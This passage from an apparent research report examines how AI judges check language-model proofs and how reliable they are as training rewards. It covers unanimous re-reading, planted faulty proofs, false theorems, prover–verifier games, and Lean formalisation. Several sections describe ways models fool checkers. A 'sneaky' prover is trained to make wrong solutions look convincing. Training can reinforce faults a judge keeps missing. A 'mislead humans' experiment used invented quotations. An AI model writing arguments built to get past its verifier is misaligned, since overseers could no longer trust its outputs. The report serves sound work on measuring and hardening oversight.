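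The first faulty step may not be the one that invalidates a proof, because language models often make a harmless slip before the fatal error. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. Selden and Selden's students show why this helps. They spent their time on the garbled notation in "Errors Galore" and overlooked that half of the argument reaches no conclusion. Asking a judge to read the whole proof and then name the first fatal step is better than asking for the first faulty one. The judge must also be able to report omissions, since a missing case has no line to quote. Incomplete arguments and similar structural errors made up 22% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted.

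The main expense is labelling, because training a judge to find faulty steps usually means paying experts to mark where the faults are. A popular shortcut is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step, and to label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that such labels matched human ones only 61–67% of the time. A capable model often corrects a mistake and goes on to reach the right answer, so the faulty step is labelled correct. When they discounted attempts that succeeded by correcting the step in question, agreement rose to 71% at best. The shortcut still judges by outcome, one step at a time. It would be useless for The Gap, because the exercise supplies the final statement and every continuation can end with it.

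### Stating the warrant for each step

A judge can't name a missing reason without noticing that the step needs one. A stricter protocol would require the author to write down the warrant for every step and the judge to decide whether each warrant is true. The Gap would then have to include a warrant between n·n = 3x and "3 divides n". The author has to supply the warrant because a judge who fills it in may credit the author with it, as the rubric judges did when they inferred claims that an answer never made.

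The idea of a warrant comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, and Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, turned that model into a training reward. A small classifier labels each sentence of a model's reasoning as a claim, evidence, a warrant, backing for a warrant, a qualifier (an expression of doubt) or one of three other kinds. The score is:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

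State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match an approved list of combinations, such as a claim alone or evidence with a warrant. Transition coherence is ½ × (1 + (good − bad)/total). Good transitions include moving from evidence to a claim, and bad ones include moving from one expression of doubt to another.

Kim and Yang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. Its share of correct final answers rose from 74.8% to 77.9% when they rewarded accuracy and length, and to 84.7% when they added TRACE. They didn't measure whether the arguments were valid.

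The formula can't detect The Gap's fault. Suppose the classifier labels "n·n = 3x" as evidence and "thus 3 divides n" as a claim. Both labels are on the approved list and the transition between them counts as good, so the two sentences score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, the maximum. If the writer admits uncertainty with "I think 3 divides n", the sentence becomes a claim with a qualifier and its state validity falls to one half. The classifier also agreed least with human annotators on warrants.

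Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE measures the structure of reasoning, not whether the steps are correct. When they used it as the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to one claim with minimal evidence. When they added a reward for length, the model wrote well-organised but irrelevant reasoning. Only the check on the final answer kept the reasoning on topic, and a task of the form "prove that X" has no such check. Rewarding warrants in proofs would therefore require a judge who tests whether each warrant is true.

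Self-explanation training, which improved students' comprehension of proofs, asks readers to do something similar. Requiring authors to state every warrant would make proofs much longer, so the protocol needs a list of facts that authors may use without justification.

### Caps and second readings

Capping the score at a fatal gap stops an invalid proof from making up the loss with presentation. Its effect depends on how well the judge recognises such gaps. Suppose a cap takes d more points than before from any proof in which the judge sees a fatal gap. Valid proofs lose (1 − α)d more on average and invalid proofs lose (1 − β)d more, so the difference between their average marks changes by

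(1 − β)d − (1 − α)d = (α − β)d

With GPT-5.5's rates on VerifierBench, each extra point widens the difference by about half a point. A judge with α below β would narrow it. A cap also penalizes valid proofs that the judge misreads. In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A cap therefore needs a written rule that distinguishes a fatal gap from an omission that one line would fix.

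Requiring judges to reread a proof and then give a verdict has mainly been done with people. In Selden and Selden's study, students gave more correct verdicts after rereading but accepted only slightly fewer invalid arguments, and there was no comparison group. A developer who doesn't want to force guesses could let the judge answer "unsure" and leave those proofs out of training.

It seems to help if a model reads more closely after its first reading. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a progressive method in which a model reads the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, the method lowered GPT-5-mini's β from about 0.34 to 0.18. It also lowered α from 0.92 to 0.85, and a proof that passes can need seven readings.

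### Hidden authors, false theorems and planted proofs

Mathematicians demand more detail when they think a student wrote a proof, so hiding the author's name should make their standards more consistent. With AI judges, hiding the name may not be enough. *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, apparently because it and the writer reasoned in similar ways, so a more independent checking stage replaced it. The paper reports this as development experience, not as a measured comparison, but it agrees with the finding that o3 judged its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. A different model may therefore be a better judge than the same model with the name removed.

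Including false theorems would test whether a judge accepts an argument because of its conclusion. Every purported proof of a false theorem is invalid, so researchers can count wrong acceptances without paying an expert to find the errors. They can also use the same invalid argument for a true theorem and a false one. A judge that accepts The Gap for multiples of 3 but rejects the same argument for multiples of 4 is probably basing its verdict on the conclusion.

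False theorems are now fairly easy to produce in bulk. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes removing one hypothesis from a known theorem and using a program to confirm a counterexample to the resulting statement. For example, removing "prime" from "if a prime p divides n², then p divides n" makes the statement false, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. The method yielded 4,707 usable records from 12,376 candidates.

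Using false theorems to test judges is still a proposal. A judge may find the counterexample and reject the proof without reading it. In that case, its low β on false theorems would be weak evidence that it can find the same fault in a proof of a true theorem. False theorems also can't be used to measure α.

A developer can partly fill this gap by planting proofs with known faults among the model's own proofs, without telling the judge which are which or counting the planted ones toward the reward. The judge's acceptance rate on the planted proofs estimates β. If the judge accepts none of m planted proofs, the 95% upper confidence bound on β is about 3/m. Showing that β is below 3% therefore takes about 100 planted proofs, and showing that it is below 0.4% takes about 750. The developer should also include proofs known to be valid, because a judge that rejects everything would otherwise look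 perfect.

One-off measurements are already possible with VerifierBench or with Ospanov and colleagues' set of olympiad solutions with planted errors. Repeating the measurement throughout training is still a proposal, but it is probably more important. As training went on, a growing share of the new credits given by Mahmoud and colleagues' weak rubric judge were wrong. A fixed set of planted proofs would miss such a change if the model had learned to write a new kind of fault. Experts would need to keep adding proofs from the current model, which is expensive.

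### Requiring eight checks to agree

An AI judge may notice a subtle fault on one reading and miss it on the next. Taking a majority vote over several independent readings helps little. It makes no difference if the judge accepts an invalid proof half the time, and it makes acceptance more likely if the judge accepts the proof more often than that. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting had almost no effect, but that rejecting a proof if the judge objected on any reading improved the results steadily as they added readings.

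Kong and colleagues use this unanimous rule to mark proofs. Their trained judge reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. If the readings are independent, the acceptance rates are α⁸ and β⁸. A judge with α = 0.95 and β = 0.5 would then have:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 and 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

With this rule, a poor judge accepts almost no invalid proofs, but it also rejects a third of the valid ones.

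Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the judge can't see the fault in 40% of invalid proofs, however often it reads them, and accepts the other 60% one time in six. A single reading still has β = 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. Eight readings catch nearly all the visible faults and none of the invisible ones:

| | α | β | α − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Eight independent readings | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
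| Eight readings with a shared blind spot | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In the last case, the unanimous rule separates valid from invalid proofs less well than a single reading does, because the extra readings wrongly reject more valid proofs and still miss the same errors.

In Kong and colleagues' data, repeated readings of a proof were far from independent. One reading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If the readings were independent, all eight would have accepted 19% of the valid proofs and less than 0.001% of the invalid ones. The actual rates were 79.4% and 15.0%, because the judge mostly repeated its verdicts. A judge that always missed the fault in 15% of the invalid proofs, and caught the others nine times in ten, would produce about the same two values of β. The rule still improved the actual judge slightly, because that judge also tended to reject the same valid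 proofs each time, so α hardly fell. If this judge were used as the reward, however, training would reinforce the faults in the 15% of invalid proofs that it kept accepting.

The rule also works better with strong judges than with weak ones. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that were officially labeled valid but that their progressive method rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the human markers had missed, nine to minor errors, and two to errors that didn't exist. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 rejections pointed to errors that didn't exist. A second verifier that checks whether reported errors are real, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, could screen out some of these false reports.

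Repeated checking takes a lot of compute when it runs on every proof in training. Stopping at the first objection saves work on invalid proofs, but a valid proof always needs all eight readings.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Prover–verifier games train both the model that writes solutions and the model that judges them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school problems with known answers to train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

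In each round, the verifier first learns to predict which solutions have the right answer. The prover then trains in two roles, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, provided the answer is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The next round trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so that it learns to reject them. In the ideal outcome, the verifier accepts every correct solution (α = 1) and no prover of the same kind can get it to accept an incorrect one (β = 0).

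Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for right answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and were right more often. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though that test was a pilot with design flaws.

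The game worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The game also lowered the prover's accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% after training only for correct answers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's original solutions and 22.3% for those of a single prover trained in the older way. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

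In both games, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so an invalid argument for a right answer counts as a success for the helpful prover. Neither experiment shows that the game would discourage The Gap. A proposed version that includes false theorems could fix this, at least in principle. The helpful prover would argue for true statements and the sneaky prover for false ones, so the verifier would be wrong whenever it accepted an argument for a false statement. The false statements would need to look as plausible as the true ones, so that the verifier learns to reject bad steps and not just improbable theorems.

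Other work lets the verifier question the prover before it decides. The guarantee behind *Trust but Verify* (2026) and similar protocols is that if a false claim survives each round of questions with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. The paper warns that the conditions for this guarantee don't automatically hold when the verifier is a fixed language model, which may miss the same point in every round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a fallible human checker without assuming independent rounds, and sets separate limits on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

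Strong models don't seem to write for weaker checkers by default. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer portions of 12 models' reasoning and measured how much these portions helped. Reasoning from leading open models helped relatively little.

### Formal proof

A formal proof removes the need to trust a reader's judgment of the steps. In the programming language Lean, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. Fluency and confidence don't affect the check, so β is effectively zero for the formal argument. Lean would reject the step "3 divides n" in The Gap until the author cited a fact that justifies it, such as the one about primes, which is in Lean's main library.

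Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one somebody meant. If a translator swaps the hypothesis and the conclusion, and the converse is also true, Lean will accept a proof of the converse. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error with Z3, a tool that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. Turning "greater than" into "less than" can change a problem's meaning without changing Z3's verdict. Of 950 translations by language models, 260 gave the expected verdict but weren't equivalent to the reference translation.

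When a faithful and an unfaithful translation have the same verdict, a judge that used only the verdict would do no better than chance at telling them apart. Singh and colleagues trained a model to compare each translation with the original problem. Some of the training examples contained planted faults, such as reversed implications, and Z3 had confirmed that each fault changed the meaning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, the model scored the faithful one higher 96% of the time. Someone must still judge whether the statement is right, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

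Lean can also help train judges of ordinary proofs. For *LeanPRM* (2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues had Claude models write each sentence of a proof together with a matching Lean step, without seeing whether the code worked. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Another model call decided whether the failure was a mathematical error or only a coding error, and tried once to repair coding errors. The models were not asked to make mistakes, so the errors were their own. This process produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

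The team trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on the ordinary sentences and these labels, and compared it with one trained in the same way on Lightman and colleagues' human labels:

| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify: competition proofs | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
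| IMO-GradingBench: olympiad proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench: finding the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench: shorter solutions | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training the judge on Lean labels worked better than training it on human labels in four of the five tests. The human labels came from short solutions with final answers, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels. In a more practical test, the judge had to choose one of 16 olympiad proofs. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, slightly better than the 32.4% expected from a random choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such judges as rewards but haven't yet done so.

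The labels are also less certain than a Lean verdict suggests. When Claude Opus 5 reread a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But for each of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 13 of the 30 steps with that label to be sound. Many of these were probably correct steps with faulty code. Training a judge on such mislabelled steps would teach it to reject valid ones, which lowers α.

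This uncertainty makes it harder to interpret the finding that four leading commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If their mistakes were independent, error rates of 20–28% would lead all four to mislabel the same proof less than once on average. The models may be prone to the same mistakes, in which case a panel of different models would have some of the same weakness as one model reading eight times. Or some of the benchmark's labels for those 26 proofs may be wrong.

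### Arguments that nobody can formalise

Much research mathematics uses concepts that Lean's libraries don't yet contain. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A model divides a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. It then checks each module separately, assuming any results the module cites are correct. Another step decides which objections are serious. Rewritten in this way, The Gap would contain a module with the premise n·n = 3x, the conclusion "3 divides n" and no proof connecting them.

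In one olympiad proof, an early module showed that a set can't contain both a number d and −d. A later module treated this as showing that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The checker caught the error when the premise was written out beside the step that used it.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that read the whole proof at once. On competition proofs, both found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false objections. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found clearly more. The main risk is that the model fills a gap while rewriting the proof. An optional extra step compares the rewritten proof with the original to catch such changes.

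Outside mathematics, an argument's premises often need evidence, and its steps usually make the conclusion likely rather than certain. Some of the same protocols could still apply. In the "mislead humans" experiment, a judge who had to find every quotation in the story before scoring an argument would have caught the invented ones, given enough time. A developer could also plant arguments with invented quotations and count how many the judge accepts. Both checks are proposals, and they work only for faults that people can agree on. When experts disagree about which of two research plans is better, nobody can assemble the set of known bad choices needed to measure β.
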